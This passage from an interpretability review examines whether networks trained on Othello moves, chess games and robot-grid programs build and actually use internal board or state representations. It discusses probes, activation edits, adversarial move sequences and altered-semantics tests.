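The new code may follow the move count rather than the player to move. Nanda and colleagues counted Black as the player to move at odd-numbered moves, and found attention heads (the parts of the network that copy information from earlier moves) that attend to every other move. Counting moves gives the right player until someone passes, when the other player moves twice in a row and the count is off by one. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, took the player from a replay of each game instead,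 and their linear probe still read 99.4% of squares correctly. But an average over all positions could hide many errors in the few that follow a pass, so only a test on those positions would show whether the feature follows the player or the count.

For empty squares, the world state ("this square is empty") is even harder to separate from its surrogate ("this square's token has not appeared"). The two agree in every legal game, so the training data could not have favoured one over the other, and the network computes both in the same step. The "empty" direction is almost the opposite of what first-layer attention heads write when a square's token has appeared, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. A probe for emptiness improved from 76.8% to 98.9% accuracy after these heads ran.

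### Discs that don't matter yet

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) confirmed the "mine" and "yours" code and looked for it in smaller networks. Even a network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from this network about as accurately as from the first layer of the full-sized network, where the probe's accuracy was 90.8%.

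To test whether the networks used this information, Hazineh and colleagues took two possible moves at the same point in a game. They edited the activations after one move so that the probe decoded the board the other move would have produced. In the eight-layer network, edits to the middle layers made the predictions resemble those for the other board, most clearly early in the game. A network with four layers and one attention head gave similar results. The edits had no such effect in one-layer networks, although the probe could decode the board there too.

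The one-layer network seems to contain information it doesn't use, and its architecture may explain why. After its only layer, the network just computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible move, and a weighted sum can't determine whether a line traps anything. Edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer network also failed, even though probes were close to their most accurate there.

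A network may be able to get 90% of the board right without working out any flips, because a disc often still belongs to the player who placed it. Hazineh and colleagues found attention heads that follow one player's moves even in a one-layer network. If the accuracy comes from a record of who played where, then training selected for that record. The partly correct board would be a by-product, so there would be selection of the board information but not selection for it.

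Full-sized networks raise a related puzzle, because they encode discs that have no bearing on the next move. Only the prediction of the next token counts towards the loss, so it isn't obvious why training would produce these features. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer the most direct evidence so far on why the Othello features form. They split the gradient for a feature at a given move into three parts:

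- The *direct* part comes from the prediction of the very next move.
- *Pre-caching* comes from later predictions, which can use the feature through attention.
- *Circuit sharing* comes from everything else. The network uses the same weights at every move, so what it learns for move 40 also changes what it computes at move 10.

These parts add up to the whole gradient. Rofin and colleagues trained a network, then trained it again with the same random seed and the same order of games, and measured how much each part moved a feature towards its final form. If *a* is the feature's current value and *a*′ its value in the finished network, the distance still to go is

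*R* = ½(*a* − *a*′)²

A part has positive influence when its training step reduces *R*. The researchers summed the influence over all of training, separately for squares that affected which next moves were legal and squares that did not. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these totals.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
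| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that mattered to the next move, the direct part and circuit sharing both helped build the feature. For the other squares, the direct part had no clear effect, and most of the influence came from circuit sharing, with a little from pre-caching. So the network encodes an irrelevant disc mainly because the same weights encode that disc when it is relevant.

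This is close to Sober's distinction at the level of a single feature. Training selects for encoding D5 at moves where D5 affects the prediction. At other moves, the feature is mostly there because the weights that produce it are useful elsewhere. The small contribution from pre-caching is an exception, because there the network benefits from having the feature early. But the method can't distinguish a direction in the activations that tracks the disc from one that tracks a pattern of moves that always agrees with the disc, because it measures how the direction reached its final form.

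The analysis also predicts that networks will encode irrelevant squares less accurately, and Rofin and colleagues found that probes did worse on those squares. They suggest that this explains why other researchers have found the encoded board to be fragile, especially when two boards allow the same next moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), one of those studies, fine-tuned Othello networks on small sets of new outputs and tested how they extrapolated. Although the networks had made legal moves nearly 100% of the time, they didn't rely on the board in the new tasks. This is less surprising if training rewarded them only for encoding the parts of the board that decide the next move.

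### A board made of local rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that the network would need 60 layers to update the board one move at a time through a long game, and it has only eight. It must therefore get the board right some other way.

On one view, OthelloGPT uses a "bag of heuristics", a large set of local rules that run in parallel, many of them only roughly correct. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second-layer neuron, reported in earlier work, that responds when a player has just moved on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. The neuron pushes the activations towards "yours" for B4, C4 and D4, because the player who has just moved will be the opponent on the next turn.

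The rule depends only on a token pattern, with A4 just played and B4 and C4 played earlier, and not on the colours of the discs. It is sometimes wrong, because the move on A4 may have been legal due to discs along row A or a diagonal, in which case the discs below it might keep their colours. The neuron therefore responds to a pattern that only roughly indicates a flip, and other neurons have to outweigh it when it fires without one.

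Singh and colleagues looked for rules like this automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each prediction used at most four yes-or-no questions. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect one way for a move to become legal. For example, a neuron may respond when a certain square is empty, the next square along a diagonal has an opponent's disc, and the one after that has the player's own.

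Removing the neurons showed that the network uses them. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two lines that can each make a move there legal, then switched off the neurons for one of them. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when only the targeted line made it legal, and by 0.031 when only the other line did (the control). Excluding the middle of the board, where the neurons seem to serve more than one function, the move lost over 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the controls.

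The differences between the two conditions are large, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways to predict it. They also replaced whole layers of rule-like neurons with their decision trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the same neurons made its predictions much worse. So the trees seem to capture most of what these neurons contribute.

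This does not establish that these neurons were selected for detecting lines of discs. The trees' inputs were the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped, but not earlier moves. If a neuron responded to some pattern of earlier moves that coincides with a line of discs, the method would still describe the neuron as following a rule about discs.

A network can use local rules and still represent a board. The rules mean that it doesn't run a single neat procedure for updating the board, but it stores their results in a common format, with directions for each square. A simple edit to one of these directions changes the network's predictions as if the disc had changed. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate probes for each square ignore the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts. Cao and colleagues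 tried a probe that combines one code for the square with another for its owner. It was 99.2% accurate with just over half as many parameters as the ordinary linear probe, so the directions for different squares seem to share some structure.

The common format gives some reason to think that training kept the direction for D4 because it tracks the disc on D4, and not because it tracks any one pattern of tokens. Training may have kept the A4 neuron for responding to a particular pattern. But many neurons adjust the D4 direction, each in response to different moves, and these moves have in common that they affect the disc on D4. Later neurons can use the direction without any record of which rule set it. The obvious reply is that all the patterns, joined by "or", make up one very long surrogate.

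The network also has more than one way to find a legal move. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the one where the board could be read, and this was more common towards the end of the game. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so cruder cues may be enough. Yet editing the network's board representation still worked in this half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. Because the network has two ways to find legal moves, deleting the board representation might leave the predictions intact, even though it had helped to lower the loss in training.

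### Other networks and other rules

A single network might have learned to represent the board by accident. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, some far larger than Li and colleagues' network. When trained on all the random games, each model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

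Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' activations with one another. When they used the best linear map to align one model's activations with another's, the average cosine similarity was often above 80% and as high as 97%. They take this as stronger evidence for a board representation than probes can give.

That seems too strong. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and with that many random games they still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so what they shared wasn't an accurate board. The comparison also measures the models only against each other, not against the true position, so they could be similar because they all encode the move number or the list of squares played.

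Changing the world that produces the tokens is a better way to find out what training favours. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) invented variants of Othello and trained networks on one game or on an equal mixture of two. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In DelFlank, players may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear. A third variant, Iago, is ordinary Othello with the tokens that name the squares scrambled.

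Networks trained on two games mostly represented the board the same way in both. Chawla and colleagues trained a probe on one game and used its directions to edit the network's representation of the board in the other. This worked nearly as well as using a probe trained on the game being edited.

For Iago, the directions looked unrelated to those for ordinary Othello until the researchers rotated them, which brought their cosine similarity to 0.98. Shuffled directions reached only 0.68 after the same procedure. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network learns abstract structure that does not depend on the surface tokens. The result shows that the structure doesn't depend on the tokens' names, but scrambling the names preserves every regularity among the tokens, so a network that had learned only surface statistics could produce the same result.

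Mixing ordinary Othello with NoMidFlip is more revealing, because the same list of moves can be legal in both games and lead to different boards. The best prediction then weighs the two games by how likely each is:

*P*(*x*) = *P*(Othello) · *u*(*x*) + *P*(NoMidFlip) · *v*(*x*)

Here *u* and *v* assign equal probability to every legal move in their respective games. To predict well, the network needs information about both boards, even though only one of the games produced the list. Probes could recover squares where the boards differed, but less accurately as the game went on.

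Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles the conflict. Neurons in the fourth layer respond to squares where the two games disagree, and they respond more strongly where the games disagree more often (a correlation of 0.975). An attention head in the fifth layer passes the result on. When the researchers pushed this circuit towards NoMidFlip, ordinary Othello's share of the probability on moves legal in only one game fell from 0.48 to 0.01. Pushing it the other way raised the share to 0.68. The network therefore uses the circuit, and the correlation suggests that it formed because training put extra capacity where telling the games apart would improve predictions.

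DelFlank supports the same explanation. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to still be legal in ordinary Othello at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. On these rare sequences, a probe recovered the ordinary board with 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%, although it recovered DelFlank boards well in typical DelFlank games. Both boards were equally consistent with the moves and the rules, but the network represented the one that had mattered for its loss much more accurately.

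This is some of the best Othello evidence about selection, because the researchers changed the training data and the features changed with it. It shows that the board features depend on how often they help with prediction, but it doesn't rule out that they track some pattern of moves that would help equally often, rather than the board itself.

### Moves that training never contained

Networks trained on legal games can still make illegal moves. When Cao and colleagues had the original network play 1,000 games against itself, 115 of the games contained an illegal move. The researchers distinguished between moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would have been legal only for the other player.

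They then took real games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations at that move. One probe told legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy (chance is 50%). Another sorted moves into legal ones and the three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy (chance is 25%).

Cao and colleagues also found a signal of illegal moves that needs no labelled examples. After an illegal move, the activations tend to change less than usual from one move to the next. A score based on this ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time. The figure rose to 75% when they first translated the activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They don't claim that the network uses this information.

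Training can't have selected a feature for marking illegal moves, because none of the 20 million training games contained one. The signal must be a side effect of features that training kept for other reasons. The neurons that handle flips may respond less to a move that traps nothing, so the activations change less. That would fit the finding that the score worked best for moves that trap nothing, at 76%, compared with 60% for moves onto occupied squares.

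## Do chess models use the board state they encode?

A network trained on random Othello games can lower its loss only by predicting which moves are legal. Chess games between people also reflect strategy, and strong players choose different moves from weak ones. A network trained on these games can therefore lower its loss by tracking the board, the players' plans or their skill, and there are more surrogates for the board. For example, White usually castles early, which moves the king off its starting square, e1, so "it is late in the game" is a fair surrogate for "White's king has left e1". A network could use that surrogate without tracking the king.

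Chess notation also omits part of the board state. UCI notation gives a move's starting and ending squares, as in f1b5, so the network has to infer that the piece on f1 is a bishop. The more familiar PGN notation gives the same move as Bb5, which identifies the piece as a bishop but omits its starting square.

### Asking where the pieces are

An early test used UCI notation itself to probe the network. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on up to 200,000 high-quality games. They then gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game, followed by a starting square such as f1. The model passed if its next token was a square that the bishop on f1 could legally reach. They tested both the piece that the player actually moved next and other pieces that could have moved.

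In a second version of the training data, 15% to 25% of the moves began with a letter for the type of piece. The test games had none of these letters.

| Training games | Legal, piece the player moved | Legal, other pieces | Legal, piece the player moved, after training with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

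A network that applied the rules to an accurate board state should do about equally well on both kinds of piece, unless some pieces are harder to move legally. The gap suggests that the network relies partly on which moves people tend to choose.

The letters are a training intervention because they directly reward the network for tracking which piece is on which square. They helped a lot with 15,000 games but made little difference with 200,000, where the share of legal predictions rose from 91.9% to 93.1% for other pieces and fell slightly for the piece the player moved. So, given enough games, training to predict moves seems to be enough to make a network track the pieces. After training with letters on the largest set, the network could also respond to the prompt "N" with the square of a movable knight. When the prompt named the type of piece about to move, the network gave a correct square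 100% of the time.

### Board and skill in one network

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks of 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe classified each square into one of 13 categories (empty, or one of six piece types belonging to either player) with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

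Li and colleagues had decoded the board much less accurately from their network trained on human Othello games. Karvonen suspected that its 133,000 training games were too few. The chess result supports this, although that experiment used a different game as well as more data.

In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen then edited the network's activations by subtracting the probe's direction for the piece the network was about to move, for instance "my pawn on c2". Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal.

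The network seems to use the direction to tell whether the square is occupied, and not just to choose which piece to move. If the direction only meant something like "the next move is from c2", subtracting it would stop the pawn from moving without removing it from any internal board. But the edited network also moved other pieces onto the vacated square. Of its moves, 14.6% were illegal on the real board and only 8.0% were illegal on the altered one, so at least 6.6% were legal only because the piece was gone.

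Skill is a different kind of hidden variable, measured on Lichess by a player's Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The network never received the ratings, but a linear probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% in an untrained network. In an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen acknowledged that the probe might be detecting something that only correlates with skill.

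To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference as a "skill vector". The larger network normally scored 69.6% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, about 1300 Elo. Subtracting the vector cut the score to 11.9%, while adding it raised the score to 72.3%. When games began with 20 random moves, the network scored only 16.7%, but adding the vector raised this to 43.2%. Without the vector, the network had apparently been predicting how weak players would continue, since the skill probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill. Karvonen's follow-up post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, points out that the vector restores only about half of the lost performance, perhaps because the edit is crude or because the network copes badly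 with strange positions.

The random openings are like the airgun pellet that fools the frog. A random number generator chose the moves, so there was no weak player to detect. The feature was wrong if its function is to track players' skill, but correct if its function is to track weak-looking moves. The second description has some support, because a list of chess moves determines the position but not the players' ratings. Strong players sometimes play badly, and the network can only estimate their strength from the moves it has seen.

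Some other chess networks receive a rating as an input, so researchers can vary it without changing the moves. *Playing Dumb* (2026) reports that changing the rating given to one such network, Maia-2, alters its choice of move while the position and weights stay the same. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) found that Maia-3 relies on deeper layers at higher ratings. But because these networks are given the rating as a label, we can't use them to determine what a feature inferred from moves was selected for.

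A probe finds only the properties that its designer chose. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, instead used sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. In the sixth layer of a chess network, they found features for a knight on f3, a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and a move that blocks a check and leaves the blocking piece pinned. So the board features aren't just a product of the probe's labels. Many other features responded only to surface properties, such as the presence of particular tokens.

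### Legal games that lead to illegal moves

A network can make legal moves 99.8% of the time partly because most positions resemble its training data. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for legal sequences of moves after which a network's top choice is illegal. They call a network *sound* if no such sequence exists, so a single one shows that it isn't.

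They trained 24 networks of the same 12-layer design, using four training recipes on each of six data sets. Three sets contained random games and three contained games by people or engines. In each test, an adversary played White and the network played Black, starting from ten moves of a training game. The adversary could make only legal moves. It looked one move ahead and chose the move that made some illegal reply as probable as possible:

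*a*\* = argmax*ₐ* max*_b* *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the game so far, *a* ranges over White's legal moves, *b* ranges over the replies that would be illegal after *a*, and *M* is the probability the network gives to *b*. For example, if the network has lost track of a white bishop, a check from that bishop would be a good choice of *a*, because it makes most of Black's natural replies illegal.

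The network trained on ten million random games by ordinary next-token prediction made legal moves 99.86% of the time in normal test games, but the adversary still forced it into an error in 97.2% of games. An opponent making random moves forced an error in 67.3% of games, and one making the moves to which the network gave the highest probability forced an error in 17.2%. Errors include declaring the game over too early, which made up 50.2 of the adversary's 97.2 percentage points, while illegal moves made up 44.5.

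The network trained on 16 million Lichess games looked much sounder, making errors in only about 39% of games against the same adversary. But the figure rose to 66.7% when the games began with 20 random moves, and to 86.4% with 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network seems sound because it steers towards familiar positions, where it gives most of its probability to a few good moves. Shorter games may also have lowered its error rate, since a network that plays well can checkmate a poor opponent before having many chances to make a mistake. Against a random opponent, the Lichess network's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on random games.

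Karvonen's skill result suggests another possible cause. After a random opening, the Lichess network may be imitating weak players. Their moves are harder to predict, so the network may give each legal move a lower probability, and an illegal move could more easily outrank them. Adding a skill vector during the adversary's games would test this.

Another training recipe replaced the move played with all the legal ones. The network was trained to give equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every square the chosen piece could reach. Networks trained this way usually lasted longer. After training on ten million random games, they survived the strongest adversary for an average of 81 moves, compared with 52 for the ordinary recipe. They still made errors in more than 99% of games, often soon after passing 150 moves, the length of the longest training games.

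Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't represent the board abstractly, since the legal moves in a position don't depend on how long the game has lasted. But a GPT-2 network learns a separate embedding for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the embeddings for places past the end of the longest training game. These late failures may therefore have little to do with how the networks represent the board.

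### Why an accurate probe can read an unused board

Balogh and Jelasity also built an adversary that chose whichever legal move made a linear probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the network chose its moves using the board that the probe reads, this should have led to many illegal moves. The probe did make more mistakes, but the network trained on ten million random games made errors in only 54.1% of games, fewer than against random moves. Only 14.4% of its illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board, so a misread board could not explain most of them.

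A third recipe trained the network and the probe together, so that training directly rewarded a readable board. On ten million random games, the probe's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 100.0% of squares, but the strongest adversary's success rate hardly changed, from 97.2% to 97.6%. Training kept a perfectly readable board in these networks because the probe's loss selected for it, even though the readable board didn't help with the moves.

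Some algebra shows how this can happen. Balogh and Jelasity's probe reads the last layer, which is also where the network computes its prediction. If *x* stands for the activations there, the scores for the next token are *Ux* and the scores for the board are *Vx*, where *U* and *V* are matrices of weights. Changing the activations by δ changes the two sets of scores by

*U*δ and *V*δ

If the directions in *U* are perpendicular to those in *V*, a change to *x* can rewrite the whole encoded board without affecting the prediction. Balogh and Jelasity measured the direction of change in *x* that would improve each output. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every network, with average cosines between 0 and about 0.03. The last layer has 768 dimensions, which is more than enough for the two sets of directions to be perpendicular.

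But this concerns only the last layer, and by then the network may have finished using the board. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to those of earlier layers, so information can remain after it has done its work. Karvonen's edits to single layers of the 8-layer network fit this explanation:

| Layer edited | Legal moves on the altered board |
|---|---|
| First | 7.7% |
| Second | 23.0% |
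| Third | 47.6% |
| Fourth | 73.4% |
| Fifth | 85.5% |
| Sixth | 77.2% |
| Seventh | 56.8% |
| Eighth (last) | 42.5% |

With no edit, 41.0% of moves were legal on the altered board. Editing the last layer therefore did almost nothing, while editing the fifth layer worked well. Late edits also failed in Othello.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Karvonen's networks used the board in their middle layers, and Balogh and Jelasity found that the board in the last layer of their networks has little effect on the next move. Those networks might also use a board in earlier layers, but only edits to their middle layers could show this. If they do, the board in the last layer would be left over from that earlier use, and there would be selection of it but not selection for it.

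Unsoundness doesn't show that a network fails to use the board state it encodes, either. A network that always used a slightly inaccurate board would also make illegal moves, and an adversary would find them. Per-square accuracy overstates how accurate the encoded boards are, because many squares are empty and easy to get right. In one network, the probe's accuracy was 95.5% per square, which means almost three wrong squares per board. Its accuracy was only 88.1% on squares where there was a piece or the probe reported one.

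### Rewarding the exact board

In the *Chess-World-Model* benchmark, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on ten million human games to output the position after every move. This trains the networks directly to track the board, so it doesn't matter whether predicting moves would give them enough incentive to do so. An answer counts as correct only if all 64 squares are right, along with 11 other labels, such as whose turn it is and which players may still castle.

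The largest transformer, with about 37 million weights, was completely correct after 99.96% of moves in new human games. It did almost as well on sequences that never occurred in training, so memorised openings can't explain the result. Its accuracy fell to 97.38% in random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones, and to 72.93% in full random games, which are nearly five times as long. The best of the other designs, Mamba-3, which updates a running summary after each move, scored 99.99% on the human games, 99.03% on the shortened random games and 81.13% on the full random games.

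Average accuracy over labels can also be misleading in long random games. Between moves 320 and 340, the transformer got 98.7% of individual labels right, but it got every label in a position right only 37.6% of the time. Some of these errors were in move counters, which hardly affect which moves are legal.

The loss in this benchmark is defined directly in terms of the board, so training clearly selected for getting the board right. Yet the networks learned methods that work better in human games than in random ones. We therefore can't conclude from the Lichess networks' failures after random openings that training rewarded them for something other than the board. Human games may contain too few positions in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Networks can, however, learn to handle unfamiliar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025)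 describes a network that learned to recognise legal moves on familiar boards first, but ended up almost perfect on unfamiliar ones too.

### Legality or strategy?

Board features could form because they help a network tell which moves are legal, or because they help it predict which legal move a player will choose. In random games, they can help only with the first task. In human games, they can help with both, but the recipe that rewards every legal move equally removes the second task while keeping the same positions. The table compares this recipe with ordinary next-token prediction in Balogh and Jelasity's networks. "Pieces read" is the probe's accuracy on squares where there was a piece or where the probe reported one.

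| Training games | Legal moves, ordinary recipe | Pieces read, ordinary recipe | Pieces read, all legal moves rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 60.1% | 56.3% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 78.6% | 68.4% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 74.7% | 70.4% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 99.8% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.9% | 91.8% | 92.6% |

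On the Lichess games, the board was slightly easier to read when the network had no incentive to predict strategy. It was slightly harder to read on the other two sets of skilled play, but also on the random games, which contain no strategy. So the need to make legal moves seems to be enough to produce board features, even when the positions come from skilled players. These figures are for the last layer, though, and probing the middle layers would be a better test.

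The quality of play in the training games also made little difference to probe accuracy in Karvonen's networks. According to the earlier post, a probe classified 99.2% of squares correctly in a network trained on Stockfish's games and 98.6% in one of the same size trained on Lichess games.

When each network was trained on 500,000 games, the probe correctly identified many more pieces in the network trained on high-quality games than in the one trained on random games, although both made legal moves about equally often. This might be because tracking pieces helps a network predict strategic moves as well as make legal ones. But pieces in skilled games tend to stand on predictable squares, which makes them easier to guess. To separate the two explanations, we would need to run the same probe on an untrained network for each data set.

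The size of the training set has the clearest effect, but that effect is hard to interpret. All the networks made three passes through their data, so the one trained on ten million random games took 20 times as many steps as the one trained on 500,000. The larger set contains more games in which the board and its surrogates differ, and the extra steps give those differences more time to change the weights. Training on the small set for 20 times as long would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra steps alone.

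The number of training games may also explain why rewarding the network for encoding the board helped in Toshniwal and colleagues' experiments but not in Balogh and Jelasity's. The piece letters improved legality far more with 15,000 games than with 200,000, and Balogh and Jelasity's smallest training set had 500,000. The results could also differ because the letters are part of the sequence, so the network predicts pieces and moves with the same output, while the joint probe has its own output and can rely on information that the network never uses to predict moves. Training with a joint probe on only 15,000 games would help tell these explanations apart.

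## What do models trained on program examples show?

In the Othello and chess experiments, the network reads a list of moves and has to work out the position. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) reverses the task. Its network reads the start and end positions and has to write the commands that lead from one to the other.

The world is an 8×8 grid containing a robot, obstacles and markers. The robot has five commands: move, turnRight, turnLeft, putMarker and pickMarker. A move into an obstacle does nothing. The programs contain no loops or conditions, so each command produces exactly one new state. A *program trace* is the sequence of states a program passes through when it runs from a given starting grid.

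Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each one from five random starting grids. Each training example lists the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program, but omits the intermediate grids. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token, then gave it new pairs of grids and took its most probable command at each step. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned all five starting grids into the correct final grids.

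However, the training loss depends on the probability that the network assigns to the particular program in the text, so training didn't directly reward programs for working. Other programs often work equally well, and the network's programs became shorter on average than the ones in the training data, even as more of them worked.

Tracking the robot would still lower the loss. Suppose one command remains and the final grid shows the robot one space ahead of its current position. A network that encodes the current state can give almost all its probability to "move", for a loss near zero. If the five commands are equally common, a network that does not encode it can at best give each a probability of 1/5, for a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61.

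### From babbling to working programs

Jin and Rinard divide training into three phases. In the first half ("babbling"), the network wrote repetitive programs, and only about 10% of them worked. At one point it responded to every set of grids with nine pickMarker commands. In the next quarter ("syntax acquisition"), the programs became much more varied, but the share that worked rose only to 25%. In the last quarter ("semantics acquisition"), variety stayed about the same while the share that worked rose above 90%.

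At regular intervals, Jin and Rinard recorded the network's activations as it wrote programs and averaged them over all the layers. They trained probes to predict the robot's state after the command the network was about to write: its position relative to its start, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. At the end of training, the geometric mean of the accuracies for these three properties was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer, and 82.3% for a probe with two.

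In the second half of training, probe accuracy rose along with the share of working programs. A straight line relating the two explained 90.4% of the variance for the linear probe, and 88.6% and 82.1% for the two larger probes.

The probes could also predict states further ahead. The largest probe was 77.3% accurate at predicting the state two commands ahead. Someone who knew the current state but not the coming commands could reach only 75.6%, by guessing that nothing would change. Jin and Rinard suggest that the network encodes what it will write. But the final grids are in the prompt, so the probe may partly be picking up where the robot has to end up.

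The probes could also read the robot's state after each of the first five commands, which suggests the network was not only recalling states from its training data. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training data never showed what the first five produce on their own. There was still some sign of recall, since the linear probe read the robot's direction more accurately after six commands (59.9%) than after five (51.5%), although longer programs should be harder to follow.

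### Changing what the commands mean

The probes, rather than the network, might be running the programs. Jin and Rinard call this the *syntactic record* hypothesis. It holds that the network stores only the starting grids and the commands so far, and that the probe learns what the commands do because its training labels are the intermediate states.

To test this, they kept the network, its activations and its programs the same, but changed what the commands mean. They reran each program under the new meanings to get a new trace, then trained a new probe to predict the new states from the original activations. The new states should be as easy to predict as the original ones if the activations hold only a list of commands, and harder to predict if the network has already computed the original states.

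The experiment used two sets of altered meanings. "Flip" swaps the meanings of turnLeft and turnRight. "Adversarial" changes all five commands: pickMarker and turnLeft turn the robot right, putMarker and move turn it left, and turnRight moves it forward. The table traces a short program run by a robot that starts at (0, 0) facing north. The coordinates give the number of spaces east and north.

| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
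|---|---|---|---|
| move | (0, 1), north | (0, 1), north | (0, 0), west |
| turnRight | (0, 1), east | (0, 1), west | (−1, 0), west |
| move | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), south |
| pickMarker | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), west |

The probes did worse on the altered meanings at the end of training:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
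| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The gaps for flip are small, which some arithmetic helps to explain. Number the directions clockwise, with north as 0, east as 1, south as 2 and west as 3. If the robot starts in direction *d*₀ and makes *r* more right turns than left turns, its direction is

*d* = *d*₀ + *r* (mod 4)

With left and right swapped, it is

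*d*′ = *d*₀ − *r* = 2*d*₀ − *d* (mod 4)

A probe can therefore compute the flipped direction from the original direction and the starting one. If *r* is even, the flipped and original directions are the same, so about half of the direction labels don't change. Flip is a weak test because the flipped states would also be easy to read from a network that had fully computed the original states.

The adversarial meanings give larger gaps, but the comparison is unfair. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) points out two flaws in the same researchers' earlier design. First, putMarker and pickMarker don't affect the probed properties under the original meanings, but both turn the robot under the adversarial meanings, so the new states are harder to compute from any record. Second, the prompt contained the final grids produced by the original meanings, which revealed information about the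 original trace.

An extra test in the first study had already suggested that the final grids mattered. When Jin and Rinard replaced them with empty grids and fed in the original random programs, the gap between the original meanings and flip almost disappeared. For the state one command back, a probe with one hidden layer scored 79.8% on the original meanings and 79.5% on flip, but only 64.7% on the adversarial meanings.

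In a follow-up that corrected both flaws, Jin and Rinard used random programs, put the starting grid where the final grid had been, and rotated the meanings of only the two turns and the move. The original states were still easier to read. For states after 6 to 10 commands, the gap was about 12 percentage points with one hidden layer and 15 with two. For shorter and longer programs, whose results had never appeared in training, it was about 4 and 7 points. Swapping only left and right gave a gap of roughly zero, as we would expect from the arithmetic.

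So the network, and not just the probe, seems to do some of the computation needed to run the program. But the network may not compute the whole state. If it stored a list of commands and a running total of turns, the original meanings would still be easier to decode than the altered ones.

### Means or by-product?

The follow-up also asks what would have happened if the training data had been different. Write *A*(*M*, *N*) for the accuracy of a probe that reads states under meanings *N* from a network trained on programs with meanings *M*. The effect of training on the real meanings *M*, instead of some alternative *M*′, is

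*A*(*M*, *M*) − *A*(*M*′, *M*)

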